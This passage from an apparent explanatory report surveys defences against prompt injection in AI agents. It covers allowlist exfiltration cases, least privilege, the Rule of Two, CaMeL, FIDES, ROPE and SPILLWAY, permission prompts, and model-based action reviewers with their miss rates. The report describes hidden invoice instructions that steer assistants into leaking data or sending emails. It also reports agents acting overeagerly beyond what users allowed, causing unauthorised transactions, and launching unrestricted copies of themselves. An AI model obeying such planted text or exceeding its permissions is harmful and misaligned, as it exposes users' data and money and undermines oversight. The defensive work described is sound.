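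The fix is another proxy, a program that intercepts traffic, inside Cowork's virtual machine. It lets a request through to the API only if the request carries the token Anthropic issued for that session, so a request with an attacker's key fails. The proxy also blocks requests that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere, a route similar to the Teams service in EchoLeak. Anthropic couldn't check for the token on its servers because requests from Cowork look the same there as requests from any other program.

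Rehberger had suggested something close to this in October, before Cowork existed, so Anthropic already had the information it needed to prevent the Cowork leak.

### What an entry on an allowlist permits

An allowlist blocks connections to every destination except those approved. Anthropic had treated its allowlist as a list of domains that were safe to contact. But by approving its own API, it had also approved every function the API offered, including uploads to any customer's account. Anthropic now treats each entry as permission to use whatever functions that destination offers.

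Several companies have made the same mistake in their products. Willison has collected cases, which the table lists alongside EchoLeak and Cowork.

| Product | What the list approved | How data could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Images from a Microsoft Teams domain | A service there fetched any address it received. |
| Salesforce Agentforce, 2025 | Images from a domain linked to Salesforce | The domain had expired, and researchers registered it themselves. |
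| Google Antigravity, 2025 | Browser visits to a site for testing web requests | Anyone could create an address there and read the requests sent to it. |
| Superhuman, 2026 | Images from the Google Docs domain | Google Forms, on the same domain, stored data contained in a request. |
| Claude Cowork, 2026 | Anthropic's API | The API accepted uploads to any account. |

Whoever approved the Google Docs domain for Superhuman, an email application, probably had pictures in mind and overlooked that strangers could create forms there. The attack sent the contents of dozens of emails to one of these forms. The Salesforce allowlist failed for a different reason, which was that the company no longer controlled the approved domain. Maintaining an allowlist therefore requires keeping track of which services each address offers and who owns it.

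Developers can approve something narrower than a whole domain, such as one function or, as Anthropic now does for its API, one customer's account. Codex's settings let developers choose which types of request to permit, as well as which domains. But allowing only requests that fetch data would not have protected Superhuman's users, because Google Forms accepted data sent in such a request.

Salesforce corrected its list of image sources, then added a check on the links its agent could generate. The list only controls what a browser loads automatically, so without the link check a user could still have clicked a link to the attacker's site.

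A list may not cover all traffic. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warns that web search and fetching bypass Cowork's egress controls. Anthropic's documentation now says fetches follow the organisation's network settings. An administrator should test this before relying on it, especially if the company's firewall allows much more than Cowork's list does.

### Google and Microsoft

Gemini's block on outside images is simpler than the rule that EchoLeak defeated, because it has no list of approved image hosts that an attacker could search for a service to exploit. Google concluded in June 2025 that EchoLeak's method didn't apply to Gemini. When the security company Tenable tested Gemini, it found further protections, such as sending links in answers through a Google address and cutting off some suspicious answers.

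Tenable therefore looked for a route that didn't depend on what Gemini displayed, and found one in the browsing tool. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes how planted instructions could make Gemini open an attacker's web address with the user's saved information and location included in it. The image and link filters didn't apply to the tool, and Gemini didn't ask for confirmation. Google has since fixed the flaw. Its central policy engine, which Gavish describes, now also has rules about using one tool after another. For example, a rule could block web browsing after Gemini has read private data.

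Google's protections also differ between products. Antigravity, its programming tool, did display outside images in November 2025. When a researcher reported that attackers could use them to steal data, Google classed this as intended behaviour. It listed leaks through Antigravity's browser agent as a known problem it was working to fix.

Microsoft says it responds to a reported leak by blocking the technique and then looking for variants. After Rehberger reported an image leak, for example, it also took steps to stop Copilot from producing certain untrusted links. This blocking doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but EchoLeak showed that a filter can miss a variant.

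The security company Checkmarx reported a data leak in Copilot Chat that needed no click. It says Microsoft didn't consider the leak a vulnerability and so made no commitment to fix it. Checkmarx contrasts this with Gemini, which blocks outside images.

In May 2026 Willison described a later case, in which Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office tasks, could send emails to the user's own inbox without approval. These emails could leak data even though no outsider received them. They could contain remote images, which the user's email program requested when the user opened the message. The image addresses could include download links for files in OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage, that worked without a login. An attacker who received one of these links could download the file.

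## Limiting permissions and separating reading from acting

An agent's permission scope is the set of data and actions it may use for a task. Least privilege is the old security principle that a program should have only the access its job requires. For example, an employer could have stopped Copilot Cowork's leak by not letting the agent send email, even to its own user. Unlike egress controls, a narrow scope can also prevent harm inside the company's own systems.

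### The clerk's rights, the assistant's rights and the task's needs

The permissions a user has, the permissions the user's agent has and the permissions the current task needs are easy to confuse. The table shows how much they can differ if the employer connects the assistant through the clerk's own login.

| | The clerk may | The assistant may | Summarising the invoice needs |
|---|---|---|---|
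| Invoice | Read it | Read it | Read it |
| Mailbox | Read and send | Read and send | Nothing |
| Shared drive | Read, edit and share | Read, edit and share | Nothing |
| Accounting system | Change payment details and pay | Change payment details and pay | Nothing |

The employer trusts the clerk with payments because the clerk can recognise an odd request and has to answer for mistakes. If the assistant gets the same rights, the employer is also partly trusting everyone whose documents it reads. If the hidden line makes the assistant send an email, the mail system sends it because the login is valid.

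Documents can still influence what an agent does under least privilege. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) distinguishes between filling in the details of an authorised task and adding to what the user authorised. If a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, a search result may supply the file's name. An instruction in the same result to send a copy to someone else would add a recipient the user never approved. In the clerk's case, the invoice can supply the total for the summary, but it can't change the task from writing a summary to sending an email.

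### What companies let people restrict

AI products offer several kinds of restriction, and each leaves something open.

| Setting | Effect in the invoice case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate read and write switches for a connector | The assistant can search the mailbox but not send from it. | It can read every old email. |
| Administrator roles | The employer, not the clerk, decides which connectors and folders staff may add. | One rule may have to suit people with different jobs. |
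| Approved sites | The assistant can open the supplier's portal but not the company's bank. | An attacker may be able to post on an approved site. |
| File-mount modes | The assistant can read the invoice folder but not change it. | It can read everything else in the folder. |
| Short-lived tokens | The assistant's access ends with the session. | An attack can finish during the session. |

Claude Cowork limits permissions in several ways. It has a read-only mode for folders, and administrators can use device-management software to limit which folders staff may connect. They can also decide which local MCP servers to enable. Session tokens carry fewer rights than the user's own login. A short-lived token is a good defence against someone who steals it and tries to use it after it expires, but it does little against an instruction hidden in a document, which takes effect while the token is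 still valid.

Removing write access can make an agent much easier to approve. Anthropic says a company can deploy a read-only database agent far more broadly than one that can change live data. In its ranking of connector actions for Lockdown Mode, OpenAI similarly rates sending something to an outsider as riskier than reading through a trusted app.

A remote connector runs on someone else's server, so its behaviour can also change after the company has approved it. Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its directory and advises customers to test any others on fake data first.

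Most of these settings stay the same from one task to the next. If the clerk uses the assistant to answer suppliers' questions in the afternoon, the employer has to allow it to send email, so it can also send email in the morning, when its only job is to summarise an invoice.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Some developers therefore use rules about combinations of powers, such as Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that users can create this combination themselves by connecting tools from different sources, and that no vendor can then fix it for them. A single tool can also combine all three, as with a GitHub connector that could read public bug reports, which anyone can write, open private code and publish that code in proposed changes.

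The trifecta covers only data theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) takes in other kinds of harm as well. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally. Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, a booking or a bank balance.

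If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work on its own. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions, or the developer must check them in another reliable way.

The clerk's assistant has all three properties if it can use the mailbox and the accounting system, so it fails both tests. The employer could remove any one of them:

- Without A, the assistant would process only invoices from trusted senders. It couldn't handle a new supplier, and someone could still hack a trusted supplier's mailbox.
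- Without B, it would open the invoice in a session with no company data. This is enough for a summary.
- Without C, it could compare the invoice with past orders, but could email only trusted recipients, or would need the clerk's approval for each message.

An assistant can still be dangerous without B. One that has no company data but can send email from the company's address passes both tests. The hidden line could supply a customer's address and the text of a false payment demand, and the assistant could send the demand from the company's real account, so A and C are enough to do harm. The employer could call the email account a sensitive system, but then almost any power to act would count as B as well as C.

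In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the Rule of Two as the best practical advice available, because it covered changes of state. He then added a correction, noting that Meta's diagram had marked the combination of untrusted inputs and the ability to change state as safe, although it can cause harm without any private data. Meta accepted the criticism and revised the diagram.

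Meta intends the rule to prevent only the most serious consequences and says it doesn't replace least privilege. It classes misinformation in an agent's answer as a less serious outcome. That seems too mild for Barracuda's invoice email, where false payment details in a summary could lead an employee to wire money to a criminal. That attack works on an assistant with only property A.

The rule also depends on what counts as a new session. Meta says an agent can sometimes change its powers partway through a session, for example by browsing the web and then losing the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The agent can also start again with an empty context, but Anthropic warns that agents increasingly keep memories and working files between sessions, and that an instruction planted in these will load each time the agent starts. A new session that opens the old session's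 notes is therefore processing untrusted input again.

### Splitting the reader from the planner

A developer can also divide the agent so that the part that reads the invoice can't call tools. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted content. A quarantined model processes that content and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as "summary 1". The privileged model can use that name to have the software display the answer, without receiving the text itself.

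This arrangement protects the bank details when the clerk asks for a summary. It can fail if the clerk asks the assistant to confirm receipt by emailing the address on the invoice. The quarantined model has to find that address, and the hidden line could make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model would then send the email to the attacker.

Researchers at Google DeepMind identified this flaw and designed a system called CaMeL to fix it, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. CaMeL's planner writes a short program from the clerk's request alone, before any part of the system has opened the invoice. In simplified form, it might look like this:

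```
invoice = read_file("invoice.pdf")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the supplier's email address", invoice)
send_email(to=address, text="We have received your invoice.")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program:

1. It opens the PDF and tags the text as coming from an outside file.
2. It gives the text to the quarantined model, which has to return something in the form of an email address. The address gets the same tag, because it came from the invoice.
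3. Before sending, it applies a rule that the recipient must be trusted. If the address is not a known contact, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the clerk.

The hidden line can change the address, but it can't add a search for bank details, because the planner has already written the program. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes a successor to CaMeL, CaMeL's tags record who may read a value as well as where it came from. The tag on the company's bank details could therefore list who may read them, and the interpreter would block sending them to anyone else.

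*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case in a mathematical model of such systems. An injected instruction can't change the subject or body of the email, but the recipient's address comes from untrusted text and stays marked as untrusted. The paper proves that changes to untrusted data can't affect any value that passes a trust test. The proof doesn't guarantee that the address is correct, so the system still needs a rule for handling it.

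The split also has a privacy benefit. Extracting an address is easier than planning a task, so a company could run a small quarantined model on its own computers. The planner's provider would then see the clerk's request but not the invoice.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, the benchmark Meta used for its detectors, while completing a comparable share of tasks. CaMeL's designers still said they had not fully solved prompt injection. Someone has to write and maintain the security rules, and users may tire of approving exceptions. Willison shares the concern about the rules, which he has found hard to get right even after two decades of work on application security.

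CaMeL did far worse on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose 60 tasks often require an agent to change its plan after reading something. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *ROPE* that it completed none of the tasks with any of the four models they tried. CaMeL is a rival to their own system, and the zero score may partly reflect how they set it up. But the result fits CaMeL's design, because a program written in advance is poorly suited to a task whose next step depends on what an email says.

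### Labels that restrict later actions

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planner decide what to do as it goes along. FIDES attaches two labels to each piece of data. An integrity label records whether an untrusted source could have influenced the data, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it.

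When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter labels. Anything partly untrusted counts as untrusted. For confidentiality, suppose Ana, Ben and Cara may read the invoice, while Ben, Cara and Dev may read the bank details. Text that draws on both may go only to the people on both lists:

{Ana, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dev} = {Ben, Cara}

FIDES checks the labels before each tool call. In the basic version of its rules, an action with serious consequences, such as a payment, can go ahead only if everything that led to it was trusted. Data can go only to recipients who are allowed to read it.

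FIDES keeps the invoice in a variable, a named container that the planner can refer to without reading its contents. An ordinary agent would instead add the invoice to its conversation. Everything afterwards would then count as untrusted, and the rules would block any payment or other consequential action.

Suppose the clerk asks for a summary to be emailed to the finance director. A quarantined model writes the summary into a second variable, and the planner emails the contents to the director. The planner took the recipient from the clerk's request, so a rule can allow the email even though its text is untrusted. The hidden line could make the summary false or empty, but it couldn't change who receives it.

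Sometimes the planner needs to learn something from the document. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an invoice is overdue. The attacker may be able to falsify the answer, but a single yes or no can't contain a new instruction. Another option is to have the model choose from a fixed list, with entries such as "schedule a meeting" or "forward the email".

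Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI has long since replaced. The task completion figures in the table are averages across the benchmark's four groups of tasks, measured without attacks. The table excludes attacks that AgentDojo wrongly counted as successful.

| System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Banking tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% | 99% |
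| Ordinary agent with label rules | 0 | 42% | 38% |
| FIDES without its rules | 21 | 61% | 65% |
| FIDES with its rules | 0 | 50% | 53% |

The rules stopped every attack, but they cut the share of tasks the agent completed from about five in six to half. Keeping text in variables recovered only some of the work that the rules blocked. FIDES did better with a better planner, completing 68% of travel tasks with OpenAI's o1 model and 41% with GPT-4o.

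The zero result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would be. A company labelling its own mailboxes and databases would not know this.

Some tasks succeeded for the wrong reason. In one, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner had access to transaction amounts and dates but not descriptions. It treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without checking further.

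Many of the banking failures were by design. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocked payments that depended on a file's contents.

### "Do what this email asks"

The main objection to separating reading from acting is that agents often have to act on what a document says. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian raise the same objection to training. If a clerk tells an agent "Pay this invoice", the amount, account number and due date all come from the supplier.

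Wang and colleagues argue that most benchmarks leave out tasks of this kind, which makes defences that isolate or reject outside content look better than they are. They tested eight defences on a benchmark that includes such tasks, and none was secure, useful and fast at the same time. Some defences stopped early on complex tasks, and some that controlled the agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run as an unprotected agent.

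Ma and colleagues designed ROPE to handle more of these tasks. It lets the agent read everything and choose its own steps, but checks where the most dangerous values came from:

1. Before anyone uses the system, its developers list the tools that can change or send something. They mark the inputs that could do harm, such as the account that receives a payment, and give each a default rule.
2. When a request arrives, a model called the router reads it and adjusts the rules. If the clerk writes "follow Alice's email", the router makes Alice a permitted source. The router never sees outside content.
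3. Before a sensitive tool call, ordinary software checks the guarded values. Under the usual rules, each must appear in the clerk's request, in a message that the email system has confirmed is from a permitted source, or in the user's own protected records.

Given the request "Pay this invoice", ROPE could allow the payment if the accounting system has a record of paying the same account before, and block it if the invoice gives a new account number. However, this would also block the first payment to an honest new supplier. In one test, a user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill and pay it, and ROPE blocked the payment because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill.

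On AgentDyn, with the small model GPT-4o-mini, ROPE cut the attack success rate from 49.6% to 0.3%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 46.7% to 36.7%. DRIFT, the best of the other low-leakage defences, completed 18.3%. Attackers who repeatedly revised their wording had almost no more success against ROPE, because it checks for matching values regardless of how persuasive the surrounding text is.

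Across all of Ma and colleagues' tests with fixed attacks, 51 attacks succeeded against ROPE. In 23, the harm was in the agent's answer to the user, which ROPE doesn't check. In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a permitted recipient. For example, one user asked the agent to send a colleague a summary of an article, and the agent also sent a phishing link from the article. In the other seven, the user had left a sensitive choice entirely to text that an attacker could write.

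ROPE's results also depend on the router. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, which relaxed two default rules over the 60 tasks. With Gemini 3 Flash as the router, 67 were relaxed and attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time. Developers can forbid the router from relaxing any rule, which stopped every attack in that test, but with the cheaper routers the agent completed no more than 18.3% of its tasks.

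*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) doesn't use the router. It relies on software often storing identities separately from free text. An email system, for example, has one field for the sender and another for the body. SPILLWAY allows an action if the user named its target or a tool returned the target in an identity field. An attacker who can write only in the body can't get an address approved this way.

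SPILLWAY also uses fixed rules to remove text that looks like an instruction. A small model can then reconsider some refused actions, but not those whose target was in the removed text. Lim and colleagues found this restriction necessary because, without the text removal, the small model approved a transfer to the attacker's account when the user had asked the agent to pay a bill.

In tests of SPILLWAY with three models on AgentDojo, none of 2,847 attempts with the benchmark's standard attack redirected an action to the attacker. With no attack under way, the agents completed 52.2% of their tasks with SPILLWAY and 54.0% without protection. Under attack, they completed 47.4% with SPILLWAY and 41.7% without it, probably because they no longer read the text that had interfered with their tasks.

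In a direct comparison, SPILLWAY completed more tasks under attack than ROPE in all seven task groups, with ROPE using its designers' preferred router. No attack redirected an action under SPILLWAY, while some succeeded against ROPE in three groups.

SPILLWAY's result of zero successful attacks may overstate its protection, because one of its removal rules targets the format of AgentDojo's standard attack. However, in a separate test on one model, the target check stopped every attack without any text removal. Lim and colleagues also tried more sophisticated attacks, but these were recordings of attacks designed for other systems, so no attacker had the chance to adapt to SPILLWAY. Even so, one recorded set succeeded 1.4% of the time.

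SPILLWAY's guarantee also depends on the attacker writing only free text. In the clerk's case, whoever emails the invoice controls the sender's address too. If the hidden line asks for the bank details in a reply to the sender, the address comes from an identity field and can pass the check. Lim and colleagues tested a version in which the attacker was the sender. SPILLWAY blocked the only attack that had worked on the unprotected agent, but one attack is too few to show whether it blocks such attacks reliably.

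The hardest requests leave the choice of action to the document, as in "do what this email asks". The AgentDyn benchmark includes eight such requests, and every defence struggled with them. Part of the difficulty lay with the agents themselves, since all four models failed the same three requests. One defence, ROPE, did handle a request to follow John's emailed instructions for updating some code. It let the agent carry out John's steps and checked the sensitive values along the way.

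*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* doesn't try to protect a user who tells an agent to follow whatever instructions a document contains, because that user has chosen to let the document determine what the agent does. The researchers quoted by Willison (2025) in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* design their agents so that they can't solve arbitrary tasks. That limit seems reasonable for an agent that can make payments. Checking that an email came from a trusted sender's account helps against impostors, but not against an attacker who has broken into the account.

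### Chrome's origin sets and what has shipped

Chrome, Google's web browser, applies some of these ideas in a product. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes how it restricts the browser's Gemini agent to certain origins. An origin is roughly one website. The full design has two sets for each task:

- Read-only origins, whose content the agent can see.
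- Read-writable origins, where the agent can also click and type.

A gating function decides which sites are relevant to the task. It isn't exposed to web content, so a planted instruction can't reach it directly. Chrome can also hide parts of a page that come from unrelated sites, such as adverts, before the model sees them.

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to copy an invoice from a supplier's portal into an online accounting system. If planted text on the portal directs the agent to the clerk's webmail, the gate should block access, because the task doesn't involve webmail. But the portal and the accounting system may both be writable, in which case the origin sets alone wouldn't stop the agent from copying another supplier's account number from the accounting system into a form on the portal.

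The decision about relevance is also less certain than CaMeL's check on where a value came from, because a model judges whether each new site the agent wants to visit fits the task, and it could be wrong. Google launched a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable set, and planned to adjust it after seeing how it affected real tasks. Chrome also has a second model that reviews proposed actions without seeing the page's content. Parker says its design partly follows Willison's two-model pattern and CaMeL.

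The table separates what people can use in a product from what researchers have shown on benchmarks.

| Design | Status |
|---|---|
| Read-only folders, administrator limits and session tokens | In Claude Cowork |
| Administrator control over connector actions | In ChatGPT for larger organisations |
| Origin sets | In Chrome, at first in the simpler version |
| Rule of Two | Meta's advice to developers, with hypothetical examples |
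| CaMeL, FIDES, ROPE and SPILLWAY | Research systems tested on benchmarks |

Developers can build a looser version of the split by having one agent read untrusted content and report structured facts to the main agent. Anthropic warns that this can backfire if the main agent trusts the report more than it would trust the original document. In the invoice case, the reading agent could return the attacker's account number in a field labelled "supplier account", and the main agent might take it as verified.

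## Asking the user before an action

A confirmation step requires the user to approve an action before it runs. Even if the other controls have failed and the clerk's assistant is ready to email the bank details, the clerk can still refuse. This protection depends on the user making the right decision, though, and during 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI handed much of the work of approving actions to a second model.

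### When a prompt protects anyone

A permission prompt asks the user to approve an action before the AI system takes it. It protects the user only if it appears before any harm is done, shows what the action will actually do, and reaches someone who can judge the action. Prompts must also be rare enough that this person reads them.

A prompt that appears before the email is sent gives the user a chance to stop it. The prompt comes too late if the assistant has already opened a web address containing the account number, or if a hook runs before the trust question, as in Claude Code. If the hidden line only makes the assistant put false payment details in the summary, there may be no prompt, because assistants don't normally need approval to write a summary.

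Showing users the true effect of an action is difficult. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the user approved an uninformative prompt, typically one that showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

An email preview is much easier to understand. But *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) warns that the action itself may not contain the information a person needs. The clerk could see the correct recipient, subject and text and still not know that white text in a PDF had prompted the email. The paper also cites work on "approval laundering", where the action that runs differs from the one the user approved.

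Which users can judge a confirmation prompt depends on the action. An accounts clerk may not be able to read a shell command, but probably knows better than a developer whether a supplier needs the company's bank details. An attack worded as a polite request is harder to catch, because a clerk who would have answered it without an AI assistant will probably approve the assistant's reply too.

As for rarity, Claude Code's early users soon stopped reading its constant requests. Security researchers call this approval fatigue.

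### What a 93% approval rate shows

Users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, by Anthropic's count. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97% and suggests that many people approve prompts by reflex.

Users who approve almost every prompt may be careless, but the approval rate alone can't establish that. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 prompts are for actions the user ought to refuse. A perfectly careful user would refuse those 30 and approve 97%, and so would someone who refused 30 at random. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approved 99.1% of the requests it received in a sample of the company's own work.

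Anthropic tested how carefully people review permission prompts by having 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue.

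This is much stronger evidence than the 93%, though it probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was replacing the prompts. But the testers knew they were being evaluated (though not on what), which should have made them more careful.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task, but refuse 3% of permission prompts. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a plan can be bad without being dangerous. Still, the difference suggests that users read questions about the direction of their work more closely than repeated requests to approve commands.

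Many users turn off at least some of the prompts. Anthropic says that 62% of users have at some point used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off. In the study of file damage, automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything. One settings file let Codex launch an unrestricted copy of itself without asking.

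One remedy is to ask less often. Claude Code's sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%, so someone who had been answering 100 a day would now answer 16, mostly about actions that reach outside the sandbox. But this reduction doesn't show that people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

Users could also write rules beforehand, when they aren't in the middle of something. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this and found that it blocked less overreach than an ordinary human-in-the-loop design. Participants wrote 140 rules, but 114 of them just told the agent to ask later. The agents then carried out 148 actions that went beyond the task, and the participants had personally approved 133 of these.

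A firm ban would have done better in one category, sharing private data. It would have stopped every overreach of that kind in the study without blocking anything the tasks required. The clerk's employer could likewise ban the assistant from sharing bank details, at least while its job is to summarise invoices. In three other categories, a ban would have blocked useful actions too.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people were often unaware of their own lapses in oversight, though its first study interviewed or observed only 12 people. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a product shouldn't treat them as a preference. It also recommends that confirmation prompts make clear what an action will lead to and whether the user can undo it.

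### Telling the model when to ask

Software can make an agent pause for approval whenever it calls a certain tool, or the developer can give the model written instructions on when to stop and ask. OpenAI uses a written confirmation policy, on by default, that requires approval before actions such as sending certain messages and making certain purchases.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of several models with and without this policy. The models worked in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales software. OpenAI designed the tasks to make mistakes likely, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra caused harm that the user hadn't asked for.

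| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside messages | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
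| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Circumvented restrictions | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some category rates are higher than the overall rate, so OpenAI presumably calculated each from the tasks that posed that particular risk.

The policy improved Sol's results a great deal, especially for transactions, where it prevented about four in five unauthorised ones. Astra, the newer model, had less room to improve because it did better without the policy than Sol did with it. Using the newer model therefore made more difference than adding the policy.

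Astra's data exfiltration rate rose from 4.3% to 4.5%, which may be chance, as OpenAI's table has no sample sizes or error margins. A possible explanation for the lack of improvement, which OpenAI doesn't discuss, is that a purchase has an obvious moment at which to ask the user, but a leak may not. If the model shares a file with a group that includes an outsider, it may not recognise this as a leak and so won't ask first.

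The test doesn't measure how real people respond when asked to confirm, and a busy clerk might still approve the email. OpenAI also describes confusing tasks rather than documents with planted instructions. The confirmation policy is only text in the model's context, so a model that follows the hidden line might also skip the question, whereas a pause enforced by software would still happen.

The rates also say little about everyday use, since OpenAI chose difficult tasks on purpose.

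### Auto mode: a reviewer that never reads the invoice

An action reviewer is a second model that checks a proposed action against the user's request and can block it. In Claude Code, Anthropic calls this arrangement auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the process:

1. Fixed rules let harmless actions through, such as reading a file or editing one in the project folder.
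2. A fast filter looks at everything else and answers yes or no. Its instructions are to block if in doubt.
3. If the filter objects, the reviewer considers the same action again and reasons it through.
4. If the answer is still no, Claude learns why and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and most of Claude's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. Anthropic also removes Claude's commentary so that it can't influence the reviewer into a bad decision. In the invoice case, the reviewer would see "Summarise this invoice" followed by a proposed email containing bank details, and could detect the mismatch without reading the invoice.

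This keeps the hidden line from reaching the reviewer directly, but the line can still influence the wording of the email, which the reviewer reads.

The reasoning stage makes auto mode less annoying but also less strict. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, while both stages together blocked 0.4%. Adding the reasoning stage also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic therefore says that auto mode catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which Claude tries to help but goes further than the user allowed.

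The test included only 52 such actions, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. In these cases, Claude had also overstepped on its own rather than been manipulated by an attacker. The full process missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but thought the user had agreed to it. For instance, a developer who asks Claude to clean up a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. The same problem could arise if a clerk tells an assistant to sort out a supplier's queries and one of them is a request for bank details.

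Anthropic's documentation now requires stricter consent. To clear a block, the user has to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers only that action. Users can also state limits in the conversation, such as not deploying anything until they have reviewed it. The reviewer enforces these limits, but it can lose one if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message that stated it. Anthropic recommends a fixed "deny" rule for anything that must never happen.

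In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers caught only six that auto mode allowed. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later attacked the reviewer with artificial examples. Anthropic used some of the successful ones to strengthen the reviewer, whose miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across those attacks and a separate set that Anthropic never received.

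In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers to Claude Code, and it has since extended this to every plan, with some exceptions. Also in August, it added the reviewer to Claude in Chrome to check actions such as opening a new website or typing into a page. Users of the extension can switch back to approving actions themselves. In late October, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its other apps.

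### Auto-review and Chrome's critic

OpenAI's equivalent in Codex, Auto-review, checks only actions that need approval, mostly because they would cross the sandbox's boundary. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustration in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and need no review. Auto-review approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer alternative for four of those, so the user has to deal with three requests instead of 720.

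On artificial tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. The second figure covers only stolen secrets, uploads to outsiders and attackers running their own code. It drops to 90.2% when deletions and data tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the additional actions the reviewer missed too minor to block. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and the company doesn't present the reviewer as a guarantee.

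According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide for Codex users, the reviewer receives the user's messages, Codex's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. Untrusted content can therefore reach the reviewer.

Google calls Chrome's reviewer the User Alignment Critic. It receives only metadata about each proposed action and vetoes any that don't serve the user's goal. After repeated vetoes, the agent can hand the task back to the user. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) confirms that the critic is still part of Chrome's automatic browsing, but neither Berschadski nor Parker reports how many attacks it stops.

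| Reviewer | What it sees besides the user's request | Does untrusted content reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's auto mode | Most tool calls, without their results | Only through what Claude writes in a tool call |
| Codex's Auto-review | Tool calls, relevant results and Codex's visible updates | Yes |
| Chrome's critic | Metadata about the proposed action | Not directly |

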